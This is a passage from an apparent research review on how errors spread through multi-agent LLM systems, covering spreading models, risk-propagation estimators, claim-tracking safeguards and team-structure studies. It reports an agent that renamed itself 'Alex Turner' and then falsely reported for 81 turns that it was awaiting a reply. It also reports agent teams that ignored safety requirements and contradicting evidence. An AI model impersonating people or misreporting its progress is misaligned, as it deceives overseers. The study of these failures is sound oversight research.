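The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that it newly adopts the claim. The claim's coverage is the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

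An agent is more likely to adopt the claim when it hears it from more agents. With β = 0.37, the chance is 37% if one upstream agent holds the claim, 1 − 0.63² = 60% if two do, and 75% if three do. This calculation assumes that each upstream agent's influence is independent, even if all three copied the figure from E. A careful agent would notice the common source and give the repetitions less weight, while a credulous one might be swayed by them more than the formula predicts.

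In an example with four agents that all read each other's messages, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Only one agent holds the claim at the start.

| Round | First agent | Each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In round 2, for example, the value for each of the others is

0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975)(1 − 0.37 × 0.37)²] = 0.69.

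The average levels off at about 0.97, where recoveries balance new adoptions. If each agent had started with a 0.25 probability of holding the claim, the average after one round would have been 0.43 instead of 0.52.

### When a small error grows

While every sⱼ(t) is small, two upstream agents will rarely pass on the claim in the same round. The product formula is then close to a simple sum, and few agents already hold the claim, so the update becomes

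sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t).

How fast this grows depends on the graph's spectral radius, ρ. Suppose one agent starts with a marker. In each round, every agent gives a copy of each marker it holds to every agent that reads its messages, then discards the originals. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of markers grows per round in the long run.

If four agents all read each other's messages, each counter becomes three every round, so ρ = 3. In a star with a hub and four workers, a counter at the hub becomes four, one at each worker, and in the next round all four go back to the hub. The number of counters quadruples every two rounds, which averages to doubling each round, so ρ = 2.

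In the long run, the simplified equation multiplies adoption by 1 − δ + βρ per round. The claim spreads if this factor is greater than 1, which means

βρ > δ.

For the four agents, the factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3 = 2.085, which raises the average from 0.25 to 0.52 in the first round. The second round would raise it to 1.09, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the condition applies only to the beginning of a cascade.

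### Fitted values and saturation

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The spectral radii in this table follow from their description of the graphs.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Coverage at the end | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% | 2 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | Depends on the links |
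| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 |

The fully connected group is still at risk despite its low transmission rate, because each agent receives messages from four others. If all four have adopted the claim, the fifth has an 84% chance of adopting it in each round.

The fitted curves typically differ from the observed coverage by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but this supports the model less than it seems to, because the researchers fitted two parameters to four points per arrangement and started every simulated agent at the same level. They also tracked a meaningless codeword and counted an agent whenever the exact word appeared in its output, so coverage measures how many agents repeated the word rather than how many adopted it.

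When fitted to runs with meaningful false claims, the model was typically off by about 17 points. Transmission was 0.22 in one framework with a star arrangement and 0.47 in another with the same arrangement, so the shape of the graph does not determine it.

A separate experiment tracked a false claim through six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each. In five, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not stop the spread. The first agent held the claim from the start, so the experiment shows how far an error can spread, not how often one arises.

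Another result casts doubt on using a single transmission rate for all links. In the two star frameworks, a claim that started at the hub reached 100% coverage, but one that started with a worker reached only 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. For a four-agent star, the simplified model predicts only about 1.7 times as much adoption when a claim starts at the hub as when it starts with a worker. Workers were apparently much more likely to adopt a claim from the hub than the hub was to adopt one from a worker.

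The recovery rate may not be constant either. Xie and colleagues argue that an error becomes harder to remove once other work builds on it. As evidence, they report that interventions at steps 2, 4 and 6 came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. But a later intervention almost by definition leaves more time for contamination. A better test would measure how often corrections succeed at each step.

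### The growth condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, a counter moves from agent to agent and disappears at the end, so ρ = 0. Then βρ is also 0 and cannot exceed δ, so the condition predicts that no error will grow, however readily agents believe each other.

Errors do travel down chains, as E's misreading did, and coverage in Xie and colleagues' chain reached 92%. The update equation explains this spread. With the fitted values and one agent holding the claim at the start, average adoption among the five agents rises from 0.20 to 0.38, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.93 over four rounds. Adoption grows by a factor of about 1.9 in the first round, whereas the condition implies a factor of 0.995.

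The condition fails because the spectral radius describes long-run growth, while an error in a chain of five agents can take at most four steps, from the first agent to the last. It could keep growing after that only if a loop carried it back to earlier agents. A more useful figure for a chain is the chance that an error gets from one end to the other in a single pass. With β = 0.92, that chance is 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

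Xie and colleagues define their chain as one-way but do not discuss its zero spectral radius. They report the condition's values only for star and fully connected systems. They do describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk. A low value is reassuring only if the graph has loops, so anyone who uses the indicator should check for loops first.

### Tracking claims by ancestry

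Xie and colleagues also built software that records where each claim came from and can stop it on the way. It sits between the agents and keeps a "lineage graph", in which each node is a claim and the links show which claims support or contradict which others. When an agent sends a message, the software does the following:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. It marks a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
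3. Depending on the setting, the software passes yellow claims on with a warning, checks only those from central agents, or checks all of them. A check uses outside evidence and a language model's judgment.
4. If any claim is red, the software returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and lets the rest through.

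E's reading of 12,000 would be yellow if nothing in the record bore on the amount, and red if the software had already confirmed a purchase order for 1,200. The method can also block a correct figure. If C's approval led the software to confirm 12,000, the software would block a later agent's correct reading of the invoice because it contradicted the record.

The researchers tested the software on three frameworks with deliberately introduced errors. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages and with two existing kinds of safeguard.

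| Method | Final result free of the error | Also usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lineage graph, yellow claims passed on | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Lineage graph, central agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Lineage graph, all yellow claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
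| Guard that checks who may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The third column matters because a safeguard can prevent an error by stopping the work. The two guards stopped the work in most runs. Checking all yellow claims instead of passing them on improved the results by only about five percentage points and used almost three times as many tokens.

Blocking was essential. Without any protection, 2.2% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 3.1% when the software identified bad claims but could not block them. When the software could block messages but did not split them into claims, 40.0% of runs ended free of the error, with large differences between runs.

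Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. On LangGraph, one of the three frameworks, the cheapest setting kept only 58.3% of runs free of the error in one group of tests. The researchers also checked claims against a knowledge base they supplied themselves, and a company without a reliable source might do worse.

In these tests, the size of βρ − δ was informative about how far errors spread, but its sign was not. In a LangGraph star, the strictest setting reduced final coverage from 80% to 4%. The fitted value of βρ − δ fell from 0.65 to 0.07 but remained positive, so the growth condition still classed the system as one in which errors grow. The same happened in a fully connected system, where coverage fell from 76% to 8%.

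The software can also process old logs to show which agent introduced a claim and which agents adopted it, though by then it is too late to stop the claim from spreading. For the invoice run, this would show the company the claim's path from E through C to P, if the software recognised the claim each time it was reworded.

### Errors can also shrink

One agent may correct another. The spreading model leaves this out, because in it contact with others can only make an agent more likely to adopt a false claim, and agents recover at a fixed rate. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three agents write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported and false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272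 at the last.

They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected the claim in 35.2% of cases, weakened the error in 19.4%, preserved it in 21.3%, made it worse in 7.3% and deleted the claim in 11.4%. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so some of the improvement came with a loss of true content.

However, the score may have fallen because the last agent was a different model, not because it corrected the others. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then LLaMA-3-70B. Still, the results for individual claims suggest that many errors disappear along the way. This is more plausible here than in Singh and Pawar's chain, where each agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

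Wrong peers also seem to influence an agent more than right peers do. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares models whose peers all gave the same answer with models whose peers disagreed. Unanimous wrong peers increased changes from right to wrong much more than unanimous right peers increased changes from wrong to right. A model of how errors spread may therefore need separate terms for the influence of right and wrong peers.

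### Models in which upstream errors only add risk

Statisticians call the formula for fᵢ(t) a noisy-OR. An agent goes wrong if at least one of several causes succeeds, and each cause may fail by chance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use a noisy-OR to estimate whether a particular output is wrong. Let u be the risk that an agent makes its own mistake, rₚ the risk that sender p is wrong, and αₚ the chance that the agent accepts p's output if it is wrong. The agent's total risk is

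r = 1 − (1 − u) ∏ₚ (1 − αₚrₚ).

For C in the invoice system, u = 0, so the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.02, the same 2% as before.

Nobody knows α during a run, so Liu and colleagues have each agent report how far it accepted each message. When the sender was wrong, receivers adopted the error in 5.0% of cases where they reported the lowest level of acceptance, and in 97.3% where they reported the highest.

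One of their cases asks how many hours each of four painters worked if they spent three-eighths of a day on a house every day for three weeks. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and a third got it right. A fourth agent, which had to combine the answers, followed the majority. Its own estimated risk of error was only 0.10. The senders' risks were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, and it reported accepting them at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30. Its total risk was therefore

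1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure whether the risks are accurate as percentages. In a chain of agents answering medical questions with Qwen3-8B, the last agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.600, and adding inherited risk raised it to 0.791. This was one of the larger gains, and in a few settings AUROC fell. The acceptance reports contributed little, since assuming that agents fully accepted every message lowered AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044.

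In this model, an agent can have a lower total risk than its sender, since it may reject most of the sender's errors. But its risk can never fall below u, and a riskier sender can never make it safer. In practice, a suspicious message might make the receiver safer. If E reported an absurd amount, C might read the whole invoice more carefully and also notice a wrong account number that it would otherwise have missed.

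### IE-Prop: separate effects for right and wrong senders

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its method, IE-Prop, first gives the receiver a local score, b, based on the receiver's uncertainty about its own output. A neural network then takes the exchange between sender and receiver as input and outputs the exchange's effect on the receiver's score if the sender was correct (c) and if the sender was wrong (w). Positive effects raise the risk and negative effects lower it.

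Since the method does not know whether the sender was correct, it weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk r:

receiver's risk = σ(b + (1 − r)c + rw), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any score into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If a receiver has several senders, the method adds their weighted effects. It works through the run in order, so a receiver's estimated risk becomes r for the next agent.

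Suppose b = −1.0, r = 0.3, c = −0.4 and w = +1.2. The score is

−1.0 + 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 1.2 = −0.92,

and σ(−0.92) is about 0.285. Without the exchange, the risk would have been σ(−1.0), or 0.27. The exchange changes little here because the two effects almost cancel out. If we knew that the sender was right, the risk would be 0.20, and if we knew that it was wrong, 0.55.

Averaging these two risks directly gives 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.30. IE-Prop instead averages the scores before it applies σ. This approximation saves computation when an agent has many senders, because the exact calculation must include every combination of right and wrong senders.

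Now suppose the receiver's message shows that it found and corrected a mistake, so the network sets w to −0.8. Raising the sender's risk from 0.3 to 0.9 then lowers the receiver's risk from 0.18 to 0.15, which cannot happen in a noisy-OR.

### How well IE-Prop works

Ganguly and colleagues tested groups of four agents arranged as a chain, a fully connected network or a hierarchy in which three specialists reported to a summariser. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They answered school mathematics questions, medical questions and questions based on web pages.

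The main comparison was with a method that read the receiver's text but not the sender's. On the mathematical and medical questions, IE-Prop had a higher AUROC in 46 of 54 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.05. In another test, following risk through more than one step raised the average AUROC in chains from 0.631 to 0.655, a gain of 0.024 that the paper's abstract gives as 0.03.

Some of the resulting scores are still too low to be useful. With the smallest model, IE-Prop's AUROC on medical questions was 0.49 to 0.53 in all three arrangements, which is no better than guessing. With the largest model and the agents arranged in a hierarchy, it reached 0.87 to 0.89 on mathematics for two of the three measures of the agents' own uncertainty.

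The comparison between IE-Prop and PropUQ-MAS also depends on the size of the model. On mathematical and medical questions, PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training, did better than IE-Prop in only 3 of 36 comparisons with the two smaller models, but in 9 of 18 with the largest. IE-Prop's advantage was also unclear on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on two sets of questions and tested it on the third, seven of nine comparisons with PropUQ-MAS showed no reliable difference. We therefore have little reason to expect IE-Prop to do better than PropUQ-MAS with the much larger models that companies use.

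One result in IE-Prop's favour is that it could still identify receivers that went wrong when the sender in a chain had answered a medical question correctly, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the largest model. This matters when a checking agent sometimes introduces errors into correct work.

But better predictions do not show that the network has learned to recognize correction. The researchers tested this by giving the trained network true information about whether each sender was right, and then false information. If c and w mean what they are intended to mean, the true information should give better predictions. In chains it did, by 0.27 in AUROC. In the fully connected system, the false information gave slightly better predictions, and in the hierarchy it was better by 0.28. Extra training made c and w match their intended meanings, but barely changed the method's ordinary predictions. A negative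 w is therefore not proof that the receiver corrected the sender. Ganguly and colleagues note that the effects are statistical associations, not causes.

### Changing graphs, several errors and early warnings

Xie and colleagues keep the graph and both rates fixed throughout a run, but real orchestrators may change the graph in response to an error. For example, if C rejected E's reading, O might send the invoice to F, and the error would have created a new path. PropUQ-MAS and IE-Prop can use whatever graph a run produced, but neither predicts how the graph would have changed if an agent had acted differently.

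The spreading model also follows only one false claim. Suppose E misreads the amount and another agent misreads the account number. If C notices one error and orders a fresh reading, that could remove both, but tracking each error separately would miss this. PropUQ-MAS and IE-Prop treat each output as simply right or wrong, so they don't show whether an agent inherited the wrong amount, the wrong account number or both.

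The methods differ in how early they can give a warning. Xie and colleagues estimate their rates from finished runs, and IE-Prop also works after a run ends. PropUQ-MAS updates its estimates after each message, so it could flag C's approval before P pays. None of them estimates the risk for a particular task before the agents start.

In *Before Agents Speak*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempt this with a noisy-OR. Their method estimates each agent's own risk of error by comparing its job description with the task. It then estimates how likely each link is to carry an error, and repeats the calculation several times so that risk can travel around loops. The method's average AUROC was 0.846 across three sets of questions and four older models, including GPT-4o.

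That is higher than most of IE-Prop's scores, but the tasks were different and probably easier to predict. Lin and colleagues deliberately gave some agents irrelevant or misleading job descriptions, so the method may partly have learned to recognise badly instructed agents. In the invoice system, it might detect that O had told C to check only the format. It would be less able to predict that E would misread a particular scan despite having a good job description.

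## Which arrangements of agents catch errors

Designers influence how far errors spread by deciding which agents do each task and which agents check the others' work. Adding C makes the invoice system more accurate, but in experiments with other systems, extra agents sometimes helped a great deal, often made little difference and sometimes did harm.

### One agent compared with four kinds of team

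Kim and Liu, with colleagues at Google and in academia, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, typically with three workers. Their post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (2026), covers 180 combinations of model, arrangement and set of tasks, and the revised paper covers 260. In the independent team, workers never exchanged messages, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The other teams used an orchestrator, a debate between peers, or a hybrid of the two. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

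The table shows how each set of tasks' best and worst teams changed the success rate, relative to a single agent.

| Tasks | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | +2% (independent) | −19% (orchestrator) |
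| Software repair | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

With an orchestrator, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Independent workers reduced success in planning from 56.8% to 17.0%.

Financial questions split easily into parts, such as revenue, costs and market comparisons, that agents can research at the same time. The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects and often need only a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. An orchestrated team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

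The researchers report that they gave all arrangements the same total number of steps, but the settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps and three workers under an orchestrator up to 45 (3 workers × 5 rounds × 3 steps). If the teams did have more steps, their gains are less impressive and their losses are more striking.

The paper also concludes that teams help little once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. In software repair, for example, GPT-5-nano solved 1 of 20 tasks alone and 7 with an orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 14 to 11. The paper calls this its most robust finding and cites a p-value of 0.004. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) But that value is for a coefficient that shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The coefficient that measures diminishing returns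 has a p-value of 0.105 in the same analysis.

### What the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and Liu's post is also the source of two often-repeated figures. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4-fold. It describes amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates. On the four sets of tasks in the original study, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, so it failed 53.4% of the time. Even a team that always failed would have a failure rate only 1/0.534 = 1.87 times as high. Independent workers succeeded 37.0% of the time, so the actual ratio is

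(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18.

For teams with an orchestrator, which succeeded 46.3% of the time, the ratio is 1.01.

The revised paper describes 17.2 and 4.4 as estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It gives the ratio of failure rates separately, as about 1.1 to 1.3.

The figure of 17.2 also cannot measure how errors spread between agents, because independent workers exchange no messages and so cannot adopt each other's errors. If agents E and F read the same invoice separately and a program joined their answers, E's misreading could end up in the result but could not affect F's answer.

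The paper's statistical model also gives little support to amplification as an explanation of failure. The model predicts success from 19 terms, including the tools available, the model's ability and several measures of coordination. With the other terms held constant, amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its combination with the single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, or 0.030 after adjusting for similarities within each set of tasks, so amplification may matter more on some tasks than on others. But about one in 19 terms would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and the result was not significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests.

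### Fewer factual errors, but no more success

Counts of factual errors provide better evidence that checking helps. The paper defines error absorption as the share of a single agent's errors that a team avoids:

(single agent's error rate − team's error rate) / single agent's error rate.

For C in the invoice system, this is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.10, or 80%. In the study, teams whose agents checked one another's work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Teams of agents that worked independently made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. The checking teams also exchanged more messages and used more computation than the independent workers, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

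Teams with an orchestrator made fewer factual errors but, on average, succeeded only about as often as a single agent. One likely reason is that teamwork adds failures of its own, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in the hybrid.

### Evidence that the checker can use

C can catch E's misreadings because it also reads the invoice. If C received only E's report of 12,000, it would have nothing to compare the figure with.

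A judge that only chooses among the agents' answers is similarly limited, because it can't correct an error when every agent is wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined cases where a majority vote among three agents gave the wrong answer. On one set of questions, none of the three had found the right answer in 83.1% of these cases. A specially trained auditor corrected 47.7% of the rest, or only about 8% of all the errors. To correct those 83.1%, a checker would have had to find the answer itself. A checker that runs on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots, as with the paired checkers discussed under dependency maps.

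Even a checker with the right evidence may not notice what it shows. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers assessed files of evidence about computer networks. Each of 24 files contained one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24. The paper recommends fixed rules for defects that people can define precisely in advance. The purchase-order rule for invoices is one such rule.

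### Why teams leave the checking to someone else

Wang and colleagues re-read failures from Who&When and found that agents often ignore evidence they already have. In 72% of 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those contradicted runs, no agent acted on the evidence. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

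The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why agents in teams overlook problems that a single agent would deal with. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

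The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will close the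 gap, or that a small gap on one task means a small gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap on the sepsis task mainly to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program. A programmer could finish its part without running the whole program on patient data, and a programmer that noticed missed cases could treat them as someone else's job.

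Several natural remedies did not reliably close the gap:

- The team added reviews by dedicated reviewers, other programmers or the manager. These remained unreliable even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- Every programmer received personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system.
- Programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
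- All nine agents shared a group chat. This partly closed the gap on the sepsis task for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was a programmer who was responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it listed the safety requirements for the whole system.

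The next table shows gains in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across five models. For the sepsis task, the last column shows how much of the gain three behaviours account for: testing the whole program on real data, noticing harm, and trying to fix that harm.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task | Share of sepsis gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
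| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |

A language model identified these behaviours from the transcripts. The lead seems to have helped mainly by getting agents to test, notice harm and fix it. The document hardly affected how often agents tested or noticed harm, but it probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the gains are causal. The last column shows only associations, because the researchers did not assign the three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours explained little of the gap, and a lead without a document made almost no difference.

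A higher safety score does not necessarily mean a better program, since a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but also treats far too many patients who don't have it. The experiment provides better evidence of how a team neglects a shared goal than of how many mistakes it corrects. It also used only Claude models.

In the invoice system, the equivalent of a safety lead would be an agent responsible for making sure the right amount leaves the bank. It would need permission to inspect every step and hold P's payment. C has a narrower job, which O's instructions can narrow further.

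### Authority and the harm a bad checker can do

A reviewer achieves little if the other agents can ignore it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared a team with a separate reviewer to a group of peers who discussed one another's work. On difficult mathematics problems, 86.1% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors, compared with 64.4% of the peers' warnings. The peers' final answers were still more accurate, because their criticism became part of the discussion that produced the answer, while the reviewer's went into a separate field for advice. Xie and colleagues' claim-tracking software likewise achieved almost nothing until it could block messages.

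But a bad checker does more damage when other agents have to follow its decisions. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Three reviewers then assessed the same solutions, and the solver could revise an answer once if a reviewer rejected it.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
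|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The solver's own model caught the most errors as a reviewer, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. The solver kept its answer in 15 of these cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three. If it had switched to a wrong answer in all 18, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved without a reviewer. Using Llama-3.1-8B as the reviewer changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

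The reviewer from another company, gpt-oss-20b, raised accuracy by 12 points and didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones. Final accuracy was higher than when the solver's own model did the reviewing, but the difference could be due to chance. The software counted unreadable reviews as approvals, including 16% of gpt-oss-20b's, which may have kept its false rejections low. The reviewers differed in ability as well as origin, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

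In the invoice example, C never spoils a correct figure. E reads 90% of all invoices correctly and C repairs another 8%, so C would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than 8.9% (0.08/0.90) of the correct readings. The company could limit this risk by letting C stop a payment but not change the amount. A false alarm would then delay a correct payment instead of replacing it with a wrong one.

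### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Checks take time and money, so a company may have to choose which cases to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates where checks are most useful when nine workers answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote.

Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, however, they all rely on the same misleading evidence, and each is wrong 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 1.96% of ordinary cases and 98.04% of misleading ones, so its overall error rate is

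0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%.

The way the system collects votes can make this worse. If three team leaders each collect three votes and pass on only their team's majority, the error rate rises to 12.42%. For example, two teams that vote 2 to 1 for "yes" outvote a third that votes 3 to 0 for "no", although five of the nine workers said "no". Passing on how many votes each answer received avoids this without additional messages.

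Suppose a verifier can replace the majority's verdict with its own and is wrong 2% of the time. Each check reduces the chance of error by the difference between the majority's error rate and the verifier's. That reduction is 24 percentage points for a 5–4 vote, which is wrong 26% of the time, and 8 points for a unanimous vote, which is wrong 10% of the time, so the verifier should check close votes first.

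The order changes if the misleading evidence is strong enough to make each worker wrong 90% of the time. All nine workers are then wrong in 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, of misleading cases, and all nine are right in 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, of ordinary ones. The other ways to reach a unanimous vote are extremely rare, so the share of unanimous votes that are wrong is

(0.1 × 0.387) / (0.1 × 0.387 + 0.9 × 0.134) = 24.3%.

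For 5–4 votes the figure is now only 20.8%, so the verifier should start with unanimous ones.

The next table compares ways of choosing which cases to check when the verifier can check about a quarter of them. It shows the share of final verdicts that are wrong.

| Each worker's error rate in misleading cases | No checks | Random cases | Close votes | Cases with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
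| 80% | 11.57% | 9.06% | 7.93% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.41% | 9.98% | 6.73% |

With the stronger misleading evidence, checking close votes is worse than choosing cases at random.

These results assume that the misleading evidence does not fool the verifier. If it always fools the verifier too, checking every case gives an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%. In the first scenario, that is slightly worse than no checks. Checking only the 5–4 votes would still reduce the rate to 10.39%.

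The calculations involve no language models, and real workers differ in skill and share errors in more complicated ways. To apply them, a company would need to compare a sample of cases at each vote margin, including unanimous ones, with known correct answers. It could then measure how often the majority and the verifier are wrong and decide where checks would prevent the most errors.

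## When no organisation holds the whole record

In every version of the invoice system so far, one company has run all the agents and owned all the records. Now suppose E belongs to a vendor that reads documents for many clients, and P belongs to the company's bank. The company still runs O and C. As before, E misreads 1,200 as 12,000, C misses the mistake and P pays.

### What each party can find out alone

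The company has the invoice, O's instruction, E's reply, C's approval and the payment request. The vendor has a log of what happened inside E. The bank has the request, the credentials that came with it and the payment.

| Question | Company | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the payment wrong? | Yes, it can compare invoice and payment | No, it never sees the payment | No, it never sees the invoice |
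| Why did O choose E over F? | Yes, if it recorded the choice | No | No |
| Which agent made the decisive error? | Yes, E or C, depending on the rule | No | No |
| Why did E read 12,000? | No | Perhaps, if it kept the scan and the log | No |
| Would E get it right on another try? | Only for E's current version | Yes, if it kept the old version | No |
| Do E and C run on the same model? | Knows only C's model | Knows only E's model | No |
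| Did a manager's permission cover the payment? | Knows what the manager granted | No | Knows what P relied on |
| What else did E's misreadings affect? | Only its own payments | Knows which scans, but not what clients did with the figures | No |

The company can identify the agent at fault but cannot inspect it. E's model may have misread a clear image, or the vendor's software may have compressed the scan until the figures blurred. Sending the scan again may not show which happened, because the vendor may have replaced E since then.

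No party can fully answer the last three questions from its own records. The company can work around the question about models by sending E invoices with known amounts and counting how many of E's misreadings C approves. This test would reveal a shared weakness whatever models the two agents run on.

Testing cannot settle the question of permission. Mishra and Sharad proved that nobody can in general infer authority from a trace, and here the grant of authority and its use are also in different companies' records. The last question matters most to outsiders. If the vendor discovers that E has misread blurred scans all month, only the vendor knows which other clients received wrong figures, and those clients may never look for the errors unless the vendor tells them.

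### The Australian framework

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines how an organisation has less control as its agents deal with other organisations' agents. The Gradient Institute wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, as a sequel to its 2025 report on governed systems. The report does not commit the government to any policy.

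The framework has three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules that they agreed among themselves or accepted from a platform. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority sets rules for all of them.

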